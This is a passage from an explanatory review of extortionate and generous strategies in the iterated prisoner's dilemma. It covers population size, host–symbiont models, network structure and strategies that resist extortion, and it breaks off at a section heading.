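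Extortion also declines in larger populations when win-stay, lose-shift isn't available. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen simulated populations in which every player enforces a linear relation between the two payoffs. This excludes win-stay, lose-shift. With two players, most populations stayed at or near the payoff for mutual defection, and extortion could persist. With ten players, populations gathered around either fully cooperative strategies or uncooperative ones, which included extortion only when the extortion factor was above about nine, as the threshold predicts. With 100 players, the average payoff was more than six times as high as with two.

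In those runs, each newcomer's strategy differed only slightly from the residents', so a population could stay at a low payoff for a long time. When newcomers could use any strategy that enforces a linear relation, payoffs still rose with population size, and cooperation spread more widely.

If extortion survives in small populations because players never play against themselves, it should lose its advantage when they can. Hilbe and colleagues tested this by having each player meet a copy of herself with probability 1/M. In a population of two, a win-stay, lose-shift player then averages 1.21 and an extortioner with χ = 2 averages 0.42, so the extortioner no longer comes out ahead. In the simulations, win-stay, lose-shift became common in small populations too. Selection no longer favoured extortion at any population size, and extortion became negligible above five players. This is the most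 direct evidence for the explanation, because the control changes only whom players meet.

Hilbe and colleagues found the same general pattern with b = 4 and b = 5, with selection strengths of 1 and 10, and with a different evolutionary process in which a new generation replaces the whole population at once. The cut-off did change, and with the payoffs that Press and Dyson had used (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), selection favoured extortion in populations of up to about 20.

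### A separate test with 1,024 players

Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, independently reached a similar conclusion using Press and Dyson's payoffs. Their argument about extortion is a short proof. Two extortioners each get P, which is 1 in this game, while an All C player who meets an extortioner with χ = 2 gets 2.25. Extortion therefore fails Maynard Smith's test for an evolutionarily stable strategy. The only exception is the limit as χ grows without bound, where the All C player's gain disappears.

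Their simulations tested a different zero-determinant strategy, an equalizer that holds every opponent to a score of 2. An equalizer player beats a win-stay, lose-shift player by 2.45 to 2. But equalizer players also hold each other to 2, while win-stay, lose-shift players score 3 against each other. Both kinds of player therefore score 2 against an equalizer player, but against a win-stay, lose-shift player, another win-stay, lose-shift player scores 3 and an equalizer player only 2.45. The replicator equation therefore predicts that win-stay, lose-shift takes over even if only 10 percent of the players use it at the start.

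Adami and Hintze checked the prediction with 1,024 simulated players. Each played one move at a time against eight random opponents, for about 500 moves per pairing, and players with higher payoffs were more likely to leave offspring. Equalizers disappeared whether they started at 40 or 60 percent of the population, roughly following the course the equation predicts. Using long but finite games, and inheritance instead of imitation, made little difference. The simulations tested equalizers rather than extortioners, so they support the general claim that winning matches isn't enough, but the case against extortion itself depends on the proof.

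The equalizer is also vulnerable to mutation. Without mutation, it narrowly beats one very forgiving strategy, because equalizer players earn 2.125 against users of that strategy, who earn 2.11 against each other. Adami and Hintze started with populations of only equalizer players and gave each of a strategy's four probabilities a 1 percent chance of changing randomly in each offspring. Averaged across 40 runs, the populations evolved to the forgiving strategy over about 500 generations. A random change to one of the four probabilities usually breaks the exact relation that makes a strategy zero-determinant. The descendants of a successful equalizer player are therefore often not equalizer players, and the equalizer does badly against many of the strategies that result.

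### Winning matches and ranking near the bottom

A much larger tournament, whose strategies were not chosen with extortion in mind, shows the same gap between winning matches and scoring well. In *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024) had 204 strategies play each other, again with Press and Dyson's payoffs. Many of these strategies remember far more than one round.

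| Strategy | Matches won | Score per round | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 0% | 2.64 | 69 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 10% | 2.62 | 88 |
| Extortion, χ = 2 | 85% | 1.82 | 200 |
| Extortion, χ = 4 | 87% | 1.82 | 201 |
| Extortion, χ = 3 | 86% | 1.81 | 202 |
| All D | 93% | 1.81 | 203 |

The extortioners spent about two thirds of their rounds in mutual defection. When Knight and colleagues put the measured scores into the replicator equation and gave every strategy an equal share at the start, only high-scoring strategies survived. They also analysed an existing set of fixation probabilities for pairs of strategies in finite populations, treating populations of two separately because the results differed from those for every other size.

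## Which strategies replace extortioners

Extortion rarely lasts in a large population, but it can help cooperation emerge afterwards, because players who would fail among defectors can often succeed among extortioners.

### A way out of defection

Two win-stay, lose-shift players each earn 2 per round when they play each other. Against an All D player, a win-stay, lose-shift player loses 0.5 per round while the defector gains 1.5. So in a large population, win-stay, lose-shift players do better than defectors only if they make up more than half of the population (in general, more than c/(b − c)). The strategy is very unlikely to spread that far by chance from a single player.

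Hilbe and colleagues found an easier route. Extortioners and defectors earn nothing from each other or from their own kind, so extortioners can replace defectors by drift alone. Win-stay, lose-shift players can then invade, provided the population is large enough for them to out-earn the extortioners. For a population of 100 with s = 1, the fixation formula gives these chances that a single newcomer's strategy takes over:

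| Newcomer | Residents | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | All D | 1 in 16 million |
| Extortioner (χ = 2) | All D | 1% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Extortioners (χ = 2) | 35% |
| Tit for tat | All D | 7% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Tit for tat | 7% |

Tit for tat can play a similar role. It replaces All D more easily than extortioners do, because two tit for tat players earn something from each other, but this also makes them harder to displace than extortioners.

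In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, populations limited to unconditional defectors (All D) and win-stay, lose-shift players consisted mostly of defectors, whatever the population size and mutation rate. Adding either extortioners or tit for tat made win-stay, lose-shift the most common strategy in sufficiently large populations, and tit for tat worked slightly better. Extortioners were never the most common strategy themselves, so Hilbe and colleagues describe them as catalysts for cooperation.

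### Generous strategies

Win-stay, lose-shift isn't a zero-determinant strategy, but Stewart and Plotkin showed that some zero-determinant strategies also do well in large populations. An extortioner claims the larger share of any gain over mutual defection. A generous player accepts the larger share of any loss compared with mutual cooperation. She enforces

R − PI = χ(R − PII), with χ greater than 1,

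so if the other player falls short of the full reward R, she falls short by χ times as much.

For example, (1, 2/11, 1, 2/11) is a generous strategy with χ = 1.5. A player using it always cooperates after the opponent cooperates, and forgives two in eleven defections on average. Against an opponent who always defects (All D), the generous player loses 0.18 per round and the defector gains 0.55. The generous player therefore falls 2.18 short of the mutual cooperation payoff of 2, which is 1.5 times the defector's shortfall of 1.45.

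If a generous player meets an extortioner with χ = 2, each enforces a relation between their payoffs. The only payoffs that satisfy both relations are 1 for the extortioner and 0.5 for the generous player. The extortioner earns more in this match, but that helps her little in a large population. Extortioners earn 0 from each other, so a generous newcomer among them does better than they do, earning 0.5. An extortionate newcomer among generous players earns 1, which is less than the 2 they earn from each other.

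Stewart and Plotkin also worked out which generous strategies are robust, meaning that no newcomer has more than the neutral chance of taking over. Under weak selection, a generous strategy is robust if

χ ≤ (2M − 1) / (M + 1).

The limit is 1.25 for three players, 1.73 for ten and 1.97 for 100, and it approaches 2 as the population grows. For two players the limit is 1, so no generous strategy qualifies. In a population of 100, a player who always returns cooperation can forgive up to 28 percent of defections.

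The limit of 2 can be derived by comparing average payoffs. In a large population under weak selection, Stewart and Plotkin's criterion reduces to whether newcomers or residents earn more when newcomers make up a third of the population. Suppose a newcomer who meets a resident falls short of the full reward by 1, so the resident falls short by χ. Newcomers meet residents in two thirds of their matches, and residents meet newcomers in one third. Even if newcomers cooperate fully with each other, they fall short by 2/3 on average, compared with χ/3 for residents. Residents therefore earn more as long as χ is below 2.

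This reasoning applies to newcomers with any length of memory, because players who share a strategy can't earn more than R from each other. Among zero-determinant strategies, only these generous ones are robust. Selection favours them as replacements for extortion and for every other zero-determinant strategy whose users don't cooperate fully with each other.

Stewart and Plotkin simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players, each starting with a randomly chosen extortion strategy. When newcomers could use any zero-determinant strategy, the populations moved on average from extortion to generosity. Extortioners earn 0 against others using the same strategy, while generous players earn 2.

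When every memory-one strategy was then allowed, selection strongly favoured the robust generous strategies, except in very small populations. Populations above that size spent more than 100 times as long near these strategies as expected by chance. As with extortion in small populations, this doesn't mean they spent most of their time near them.

### Good strategies, partners and rivals

Generous strategies belong to a broader group whose members need not enforce an exact relation between the players' payoffs. Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, calls a strategy "good" if its user always cooperates after mutual cooperation and her opponent can't earn R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, or more unless both players earn exactly R. An opponent maximizing his own payoff then has to cooperate fully.

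To find these strategies, suppose that she always cooperates after CC. She can then stop cooperating only after he exploits her (CD), and she stops with probability 1 − pCD. She starts again only after DC or DD. In the long run, she must stop as often as she starts.

Compared with the 2 he would earn from steady cooperation, he gains 1 in each CD round, but he loses 3 in each DC round and 2 in each DD round. Akin combines these facts to show that her strategy is good exactly when

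pDC < 3(1 − pCD) and pDD < 2(1 − pCD).

For other values of b and c, the 3 becomes b/c and the 2 becomes b/c − 1. Tit for tat passes both tests, as do all the generous strategies. Win-stay, lose-shift has pDD = 1 and pCD = 0, so it passes only if b is more than twice c. All C fails because its user never responds to being exploited.

Akin also points out an advantage of good strategies that sometimes cooperate after CD and after DD. If a mistake interrupts cooperation between two players using such strategies, they always return to cooperating, whereas two tit for tat players may not.

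Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, extend the idea to games that may end and contrast it with its competitive opposite. A player with a partner strategy is never the first to defect, and if she earns less than R, so does her opponent. A player with a rival strategy never earns less than her opponent. With b = 3 and c = 1, the familiar strategies fall into these classes in an endless game without mistakes:

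| Strategy | Partner | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | Yes | No |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Yes | No |
| Tit for tat | Yes | Yes |
| Extortion | No | Yes |
| All D | No | Yes |
| All C | No | No |

If the game may end, no strategy can be both a partner and a rival, because a partner must never be the first to defect and a rival must never be the first to cooperate. A rival that cooperated first would score less than an All D player. A partner strategy also needs a high enough chance of another round. Tit for tat is a partner strategy if that chance is above 1/3, and win-stay, lose-shift is one if it is above 1/2.

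Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund review the work on evolving populations and conclude that partners do well and rivals do poorly. Extortioners are rivals that never lose a match but do poorly because they earn nothing from each other.

Players with longer memories may be able to avoid this trade-off. In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020), Murase and Baek searched exhaustively for strategies that are both partner and rival. They found several, including CAPRI ("cooperate, accept, punish, recover, and defect otherwise"), which did very well in evolutionary simulations under a broad range of conditions. In *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (2023), they note that no memory-one strategy is both. Tit for tat comes close, but its users no longer cooperate fully with each other when players make occasional mistakes.

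In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) identify the partners among strategies that respond to the opponent's last n moves. Partners sustain cooperation even against opponents who remember more than n moves.

### Win-stay, lose-shift or generosity?

Researchers agree that cooperative strategies replace extortion in large populations, but they disagree about which ones do best. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations with all memory-one strategies, large populations spent nearly all their time near win-stay, lose-shift. Stewart and Plotkin found that win-stay, lose-shift isn't robust by their standard and that generous strategies sometimes outperform it.

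Differences in the strength of selection explain part of the disagreement. Under weak selection, a new strategy can take over even if its users initially earn less than the residents, so the outcome depends partly on how much the residents lose as it spreads.

An All D player who meets a win-stay, lose-shift player earns 0.5 less than the reward for mutual cooperation, while the opponent earns 2.5 less. All D players can't profit from this for long because they earn nothing from each other. Newcomers who exploited win-stay, lose-shift players in the same way but cooperated with each other would do better. Stewart and Plotkin identified a strategy that selection favours as a replacement for win-stay, lose-shift.

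Under strong selection, a newcomer has to earn at least as much as the residents from the start. Stewart and Plotkin (2014) showed in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* that the cooperative strategies robust under strong selection are exactly those that pass Akin's two tests. Win-stay, lose-shift is one of them if b is more than twice c. Generous strategies are robust in this sense whatever the ratio of b to c, so they have a clear advantage when c is high relative to b.

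The mutation rate also matters. Win-stay, lose-shift players and generous players cooperate fully with each other, so their relative success depends on how well they do against other strategies. In Stewart and Plotkin's simulations with a few classic strategies, generous players did particularly well when mutations were frequent, probably because frequent mutation keeps introducing defectors. A win-stay, lose-shift player loses 0.5 per round to a defector, while the generous player in the earlier example loses only 0.18.

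The outcome also depended on population size and the available strategies. Neither strategy is best in general, and the two findings about how long populations spend near each one are compatible. Stewart and Plotkin themselves found that selection strongly favoured strategies close to win-stay, lose-shift.

### From defection to generosity and back

Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen used adaptive dynamics to trace how populations evolve from extortion to generosity. In this method, newcomers differ only slightly from residents, and the population moves in the direction in which newcomers do best. They considered only strategies that enforce a linear relation between the two players' payoffs, and called the generous ones "compliant".

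In the donation game, such players need to respond only to the other player's last move, so two numbers describe each strategy: p, the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and q, the probability after he defected. In a large population, the path then has these stages:

1. Everyone plays All D, so p and q are both 0. Nobody ever cooperates, so p has no effect on payoffs and can drift upwards.
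2. Once p passes 1/3, the residents are extortioners. Cooperating costs a newcomer 1 but brings him 3p in the next round, which is now more than 1. Selection favours newcomers who cooperate more.
3. The population reaches full cooperation, with p = 1 and a low q. Nobody defects, so q has no effect on payoffs and can drift upwards.
4. Once q passes 2/3, the residents forgive too much. Defecting saves a newcomer 1 and costs him only 3(1 − q) in the next round, which is now less than 1. Selection favours newcomers who defect more, and the population returns to the neighbourhood of All D.

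At the turning points, p = 1/3 and q = 2/3, the residents are equalizers. Populations pass through extortion as they leave defection and through unconditional kindness as they leave cooperation.

Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen found that generous strategies in a finite population withstand these small changes if χ is below M − 1, which is 99 for a population of 100. This limit is much looser than Stewart and Plotkin's limit of 1.97, which protects a population against any newcomer.

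Akin proved a related result for infinitely large populations without mutation. If every strategy present makes the two players' payoffs rise and fall together, as extortionate and generous strategies do, then the strategy whose users earn the most from each other takes over, however rare it is at the start. An extortionate strategy can't take over this way unless all the others are extortionate too.

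Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen tested whether extortion helps populations escape from defection by repeating their simulations and rejecting every newcomer whose strategy was close to extortion. Removing extortioners lowered average payoffs at every population size. The loss was greatest in large populations, which hardly ever reached cooperation without them.

This is strong evidence that extortion catalyzes the evolution of cooperation when strategies change in small steps. Extortion is less necessary when newcomers can use very different strategies, because a cooperative strategy can invade directly.

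### When the payoffs evolve too

All these results are for fixed b and c. In their 2014 study, Stewart and Plotkin let players' payoffs change along with their strategies. They simulated 100,000 populations of 100 players, starting with b = 3 and c = 1. Once the strategies had settled, they also introduced mutations that raised or lowered a player's benefit and cost together, according to b = 1.25c + 1.75.

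At first, most populations cooperated. Among cooperators, a player with a higher b and c earns more, since b − c rises with c, so selection favoured higher stakes. But the ratio b/c fell, which made defection harder to resist. Stewart and Plotkin's formulas show the effect on the strategies that are robust under strong selection:

| c | b | Reward b − c | Ratio b/c | Cooperative strategies that are robust | Defecting strategies that are robust |
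|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 71% | 13% |
| 2 | 4.25 | 2.25 | 2.13 | 51% | 19% |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 1.6 | 26% | 27% |
| 10 | 14.25 | 4.25 | 1.43 | 18% | 32% |

Here the cooperative strategies are those with pCC = 1, and the defecting ones are those with pDD = 0. Win-stay, lose-shift stops being robust when c reaches 2.33.

Cooperation collapsed in the simulations, and defectors came to dominate. Average payoffs often fell, even though the payoff for mutual cooperation was higher than ever. Cooperation also collapsed when selection was weak, when strategies changed in small steps, and when payoffs changed less often than strategies.

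A large population therefore doesn't guarantee cooperation, but extortion isn't stable even when cooperation collapses. By Stewart and Plotkin's conditions, All D is a robust defecting strategy, but no extortion strategy is, whatever the values of b and c. A player who responds only to her opponent's last move is an extortioner if she never cooperates after a defection and cooperates after a cooperation with a probability above c/b but below 1. For her strategy to be robust, that probability would have to be below c/b, and her opponent would then have no reason to cooperate.

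Whether cooperation collapses depends on how the payoffs can change. Cooperation remains stable if benefits can rise while costs stay the same. It becomes more common if costs rise faster than benefits and each mutation affects only the player who carries it. In another version, cooperators could evolve to recover part of the benefit they lose to defectors. Cooperation collapsed at first, but the game then stopped being a prisoner's dilemma, and most populations settled into taking turns at cooperating and defecting.

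Stewart and Plotkin cite marine bacteria as a natural example of benefits and costs rising together. These bacteria release iron-gathering molecules that their neighbours can also use. A mutation that improves a bacterium's uptake of these molecules brings it more iron but also uses more energy. Defectors are often common among these bacteria, as the model predicts, although other causes could produce the same pattern.

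## Conditions under which extortion lasts in large populations

In a large population, extortioners fail because they end up playing each other and earn nothing. They can avoid this if they belong to one population and their victims to another. Hilbe and colleagues give the examples of buyers and sellers, rulers and subjects, and a host species and its symbionts, such as the bacteria that live inside it. A host plays only against symbionts and competes only with other hosts. If every symbiont always cooperates, a host that extorts with χ = 2 earns 2.29 per round, however many other hosts do the same.

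### Hosts and symbionts

Dividing the players into hosts and symbionts doesn't by itself make extortion last. A symbiont's best reply to an extortionate host is to always cooperate (All C), so unconditional cooperators spread among the symbionts. But a host can earn even more from these cooperators, 3 per round, by always defecting (All D), so All D spreads among the hosts. The cooperative symbionts then lose 1 per round and die out, and both sides end up earning nothing.

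Hilbe and colleagues found that extortion can last if hosts evolve much more slowly than their symbionts. They simulated 40 hosts, each with its own 20 symbionts, for 2,000 host generations, with b = 3 and c = 1. In both species, organisms with higher payoffs were more likely to reproduce, and each newborn replaced a random member of its species. A symbiont's offspring stayed with the same host, while a newborn host acquired its symbionts from other hosts. Mutations slightly changed one of the probabilities in a memory-one strategy. All organisms cooperated unconditionally at the start.

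When both species evolved at the same speed, both moved towards All D and neither extorted the other. When symbionts evolved 200 times as fast as hosts, they did better at first, because they quickly stopped cooperating with hosts that still cooperated with them. But in the long run, the hosts evolved extortion strategies and forced the symbionts to cooperate. The hosts ended up with more than the mutual cooperation payoff of 2 per round, while the symbionts got close to 0. On average, the hosts' surplus was more than ten times the symbionts'.

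The host population of 40 is well above the size of about ten at which selection stopped favouring extortion in the one-population simulations. But Hilbe and colleagues show only a typical run at each of two ratios of evolutionary speed, 1 and 200, so it is unclear how much faster one population must evolve than the other for extortion to last.

### Why the slower side wins

Fast-evolving symbionts adapt to a host's strategy long before the host population changes. A host's success then depends mostly on what it earns from symbionts that have already adapted. With b = 3 and c = 1, hosts earn:

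| Host's strategy | While symbionts always cooperate | Once symbionts play their best reply |
|---|---|---|
| All C | 2 | −1 |
| All D | 3 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | 2 | 2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.5 | 2 |
| Extortion, χ = 2 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Extortion, χ = 10 | 2.58 | 2.58 |

If both species evolve at the same speed, a host that switches to All D can profit and reproduce before its symbionts react. The middle column then matters most, so All D does best. If the symbionts react first, the right-hand column matters most, so the greedier extortioner does best.

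Biologists call this advantage of the slower side the Red King effect. In the more familiar Red Queen effect, a species must instead evolve quickly just to keep up with another. The slow host is in much the same position as Press and Dyson's extortioner who has "gone to lunch" and no longer adjusts its strategy, so a symbiont gains nothing by holding out for a better deal.

Frean and Abraham (2004), in *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations*, had described the same effect eight years before Press and Dyson's paper. In their model, organisms choose how much to cooperate, on a scale from 0 to 1. A host gives H₀ to a symbiont that doesn't cooperate at all and H₁ to one that cooperates fully, with amounts in between for partial cooperation. A symbiont that goes from no cooperation to full cooperation pays c and gets back an extra b(H₁ − H₀), so it gains by cooperating if

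H₁ − H₀ > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/3. The host does best by giving nothing to a defector and just over 1/3 to a full cooperator. Such a host, which Frean and Abraham call a miser, earns almost 2.67, while the symbiont earns barely more than 0. An extortioner approaches the same payoffs as χ grows without limit.

In another simulation, 100 hosts had 25 symbionts each, and every new host received a random set of symbionts. After about 20 host generations, the symbionts averaged less than a tenth of the hosts' payoff. Occasionally a mutation made a host slightly too stingy. Its symbionts then stopped cooperating, the host's payoff fell, and selection removed the host.

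Misers succeeded only if they could respond to each symbiont individually. When hosts responded to the average cooperation of all their symbionts, both sides ended up defecting. With b = 3 and c = 1, a symbiont that defects saves 1, but if all 25 symbionts share the penalty, it loses at most 0.12.

Frean and Abraham wanted to explain why many symbionts seem to gain so little from their hosts. Bacteria that fix nitrogen for legumes, for example, reproduce well in the soil, but most hardly reproduce inside the plant's root nodules. They expected real hosts to be less extreme than the misers in their model, because symbionts may be able to leave a miserly host, or such a host may support fewer of them. Selection also barely favours cooperation among symbionts that gain almost nothing from it.

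Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, showed that faster evolution can be an advantage when several individuals interact at once, even where slower evolution is an advantage in two-player interactions. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, found that the advantage can shift between the faster- and slower-evolving species if the model includes rewards, or if the species differ in their payoffs or number of cooperative partners. Both studies are about mutually beneficial relationships in general, so they don't directly show when extortion would fail.

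*When Less is More* (2025) describes a similar advantage in a game where senders can deceive receivers. In large finite populations, players in the slower-evolving role were almost certain to win, because they could exploit the strategy that had become fixed in the faster-evolving role. This differs from the host and symbiont model, where the hosts profit because the symbionts keep adapting to them.

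### Recognising one's own kind

A symbiont can't pass itself off as a host, so belonging to a different species works as what Hilbe and colleagues call a "cheater-proof tag". Within a single population, extortioners would need some other way to recognise each other. Adami and Hintze studied players who carry a tag, cooperate with other carriers, and use a zero-determinant strategy against everyone else.

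The worked examples use Press and Dyson's payoffs and the equalizer strategy that holds an opponent's payoff to 2. Without tags, equalizer players lose to All D players, because in each pairing the All D player gets 2 and the equalizer player gets 0.75. With tags, equalizer players can recognise each other and earn 3 when they meet, and they take over if they start with more than 20 percent of the population. If the defectors also recognise and cooperate with their own kind, equalizer players need to start with more than 69 percent.

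By the same calculation, tagged extortioners in the donation game with χ = 2 would earn 2 from each other instead of 0. In a large population, they would take over from win-stay, lose-shift players if their starting share were more than 42 percent. Untagged extortioners lose from any starting share.

Faked tags undo this advantage. A defector with a fake tag gets 3 from every extortioner who trusts it, and the extortioner loses 1. In a large population of tagged extortioners and these impostors, the impostors always average 1 more, so they take over and everyone ends up with 0. Players willing to cooperate also have a reason to fake the tag, because it protects them from extortion. Once everyone carries it, extortioners can no longer use it to choose their victims. They could agree on a new tag, but others could copy that one too. Adami and Hintze conclude that the advantage wouldn't last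 long.

Players could also recognise each other by their moves, which requires remembering more than one round. But moves can be faked too. Adami and Hintze point out that a mimic who played enough like an extortioner would avoid being extorted and could then subtly exploit the extortioners.

### Selective extortion in a tournament

Adami and Hintze had only suggested that longer-memory strategies could choose whom to exploit. Knight and colleagues looked for this behaviour in their tournament of 204 strategies, where the fixed extortioners had finished near the bottom. To include players who don't follow Press and Dyson's formula, they used the record of each match to estimate how often a player cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. They then measured how far these four rates were from the nearest set that satisfies the equations for extortion.

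By this measure, the highest scorers didn't extort each other, but they came close to extortion against many lower-ranked strategies and often ended up in mutual defection with the weakest. The top strategy scored 2.94 points per round, just below the 3 points for mutual cooperation, although it won only 23 percent of its matches. The programmers had used machine learning to train these strategies for high scores, not for extortion.

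It's less clear how much selective extortion contributed to those scores. Knight and colleagues write that no memory-one strategy can extort selectively, yet a memory-one strategy came fourth with 2.91 points. A strategy could therefore score almost as well without extorting selectively.

A small distance from extortion indicates extortion only if the estimated extortion factor is also greater than one. Players that always defect (All D) extort nobody, but their average distance was only 0.06, compared with about 0.02 for the fixed extortioners.

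In Knight and colleagues' replicator analysis, 39 strategies each ended up with more than 1 percent of the population. The most successful strategies were typically far from extortion in most of their matches and close to it in a few. This suggests that players who sometimes extort can last in a large population, provided they cooperate with other successful players.

### Extortion on networks

In most of these models, any two players in a population are equally likely to meet. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Evolution of extortion in structured populations*, instead placed players either on a square grid, where each plays only against four neighbours, or on a scale-free network, where a few players have very many neighbours. Players could use All C, All D or extortion. The results were much the same on both networks, but they depended heavily on how players changed their strategies.

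Under imitation, players could copy only their neighbours. Extortioners always died out if the benefit-to-cost ratio of cooperation was high enough for cooperators to survive among defectors. Otherwise the cooperators died out and left a mixture of defectors and extortioners. Defectors were usually in the majority by then, so drift was much more likely to leave only defectors than only extortioners.

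Extortion lasted under another rule, myopic best response. A player considers a random alternative strategy, works out what it would earn against her present neighbours, and usually switches if it would earn more. The rule is myopic because she ignores how her neighbours might react. Unlike an imitator, she can adopt a strategy that none of her neighbours is using.

With b = 3, c = 1 and χ = 2, a player on the grid would earn these totals:

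| Her four neighbours | As All C | As an extortioner | As All D |
|---|---|---|---|
| All C | 8 | 9.14 | 12 |
| Extortioners | 4.57 | 0 | 0 |
| All D | −4 | 0 | 0 |

Small groups of extortioners form by chance among defectors, and a player surrounded by extortioners does best by cooperating. Once there are many cooperators, defecting works best, so defectors spread and the cycle starts again. Szolnoki and Perc compare the extortioners to a Trojan horse that lets cooperators in among the defectors.

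Extortioners allowed cooperators to survive at much lower ratios of benefit to cost. Szolnoki and Perc kept b − c at 1 and varied b. Without extortioners, cooperators disappeared once b reached 1.09, where the benefit is about 12 times the cost. With extortioners (χ = 1.5), some cooperators survived almost until b reached 2, where the benefit is twice the cost.

If players can't choose All D, cooperators and extortioners form a checkerboard in which no extortioner plays another. This pattern helps explain why best response and imitation give such different results. With the payoffs in the table, each extortioner on a perfect checkerboard earns 9.14 and each cooperator 4.57. Under best response, a cooperator keeps her strategy because she would earn 0 as an extortioner surrounded by four others. Under imitation, she compares herself with a neighbour who earns twice as much and is likely to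 copy the neighbour's strategy. She then earns nothing, and each of the four extortioners around her has one fewer cooperator to exploit.

### Adding stronger competitors

Szolnoki and Perc (2014) added tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift to this model in *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*. Under imitation on the grid, neither extortioners nor unconditional cooperators survived at any value of b. Win-stay, lose-shift took over the grid under best response when b was low, but all five strategies coexisted above a certain value of b. On the scale-free network, they coexisted at every value of b tested.

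Extortion survived in populations of 10,000 to a million players, so its survival didn't depend on the population being small. But extortioners made up a much smaller share than in the three-strategy model, and raising χ increased that share only slightly. Halving every payoff in the game with b = 3 and c = 1 gives b = 1.5 on Szolnoki and Perc's scale. At that value, win-stay, lose-shift still takes over the grid.

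Szolnoki and Perc's model wrongly gives a win-stay, lose-shift player and an extortioner the same payoff when they meet. By the definition of extortion, the win-stay, lose-shift player should get only two thirds as much when χ = 1.5. The error favours win-stay, lose-shift, so it probably doesn't explain why extortioners survived.

Wu and Rong (2014), in *Boosting cooperation by involving extortion in spatial Prisoner's dilemma*, tried a rule that requires even less calculation. Each player has an aspiration level, the average payoff per neighbour that she considers good enough. If she earns less, she is likely to switch to another strategy, chosen at random. On a grid of about 40,000 players who could use All C, All D or extortion, extortion lasted at every aspiration level between 0 and the payoff for mutual cooperation.

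Cooperators and extortioners again formed checkerboard patches. In one case Wu and Rong examined, with b = 1.6, c = 0.6 and χ = 1.5, a cooperator gets 0.73 from each extortionate neighbour, who gets 1.10 in return. At an aspiration level of 0.3, both are satisfied. Two neighbouring extortioners get nothing from each other, so a group of them soon breaks up. Cooperators were the most common type in this case, followed by extortioners and then defectors.

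### Who meets whom, and what selection compares

To last, extortioners need more than a way to avoid each other. In a single population whose members imitate high earners, win-stay, lose-shift players still earn more from each other than an extortioner earns from them, so they have no reason to copy the extortioner.

Hosts compete only with other hosts, so they don't have to earn more than the symbionts they extort. Because symbionts evolve faster, selection among hosts favours the strategies that earn the most after the symbionts have adapted. Players who update their strategies by best response or an aspiration level don't compare their payoffs with their neighbours'. Extortioners who recognise each other by a tag cooperate when they meet, but they still have to earn more than everyone else in the population. Against win-stay, lose-shift, they therefore need to make up a large share of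 the players from the start.

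## What happens when the other player refuses to give in

Press and Dyson's extortioner fixes her strategy and leaves her opponent to adapt, but he can do the same to her. If he commits to a strategy first and she adapts to seek a higher payoff, the outcome depends on how his strategy responds when she demands more.

Suppose he plays (1, 1/4, 1, 1/4) in the donation game. He always cooperates after she has cooperated, and he forgives a quarter of her defections. This is a generous strategy with a factor of 1.8. Against it, extortioners do as follows:

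| Her extortion factor χ | She cooperates | He cooperates | She earns | He earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 84% | 88% | 1.80 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 38% | 54% | 1.23 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 20% | 40% | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 15% | 36% | 0.94 | 0.09 |

She does best by demanding almost nothing extra. Cooperating costs her 1 but raises his chance of cooperating in the next round from a quarter to certainty, which is worth 3 × 3/4 = 2.25 to her. Each cooperative move therefore brings her a net 1.25. If she never cooperated, she would still get 0.75 per round from his forgiveness, so her payoff is

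0.75 + 1.25 × the share of rounds in which she cooperates.

Extortioners succeed by making it profitable for the victim to cooperate, but when the victim refuses to give in, the extortioner is the one who gains by cooperating. She loses 1.25 in payoff each time she doesn't, so a greedier extortioner, who cooperates less often, loses more.

### Unbending strategies

Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, call a strategy unbending if, against an extortioner, her payoff falls steadily as the extortion factor χ rises, and both players' payoffs depend only on χ, not on which of the many strategies with that χ she uses. For instance, (5/7, 0, 5/7, 0) and (6/7, 1/2, 5/14, 0) both enforce χ = 2, but they earn different amounts against some opponents, so an extortioner could reduce her losses by switching between them. Switching would not help her against an unbending opponent, because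 both strategies would earn the same amount.

Chen and Fu found four classes of strategies that meet the second condition, and worked out which members also meet the first. Class D contains the generous strategies and all intermediate zero-determinant strategies whose users earn more than P against each other. For a player who responds only to the opponent's last move, the test is that he sometimes forgives defection and that his probability of cooperating is higher after a cooperation than after a defection by more than c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player who always returns cooperation must forgive some defections, but fewer than two thirds of them.

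Tit for tat lies on the edge of this class because it never forgives a defection. An extortioner earns 0 against it whether she demands χ = 5 or χ = 2, so she gains nothing by lowering χ unless she gives up extortion altogether. A slightly more forgiving strategy gives her a reason to lower χ gradually.

Members of class A always continue mutual cooperation, and always defect again after exploiting a cooperator. The best known is PSO Gambler, roughly (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12). It came from particle swarm optimisation, a search method in which many candidate solutions move towards the best found so far. The search was for a high-scoring strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the strategy's resistance to extortion was a by-product.

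The other two classes matter less here. Class C strategies cooperate with the same probability after every outcome except mutual defection. Class B exists only if T + S < 2P, meaning that one-sided cooperation leaves the pair worse off in total than mutual defection. That can't happen in the donation game, because every cooperative move creates a surplus of b − c.

### Why win-stay, lose-shift rewards greed

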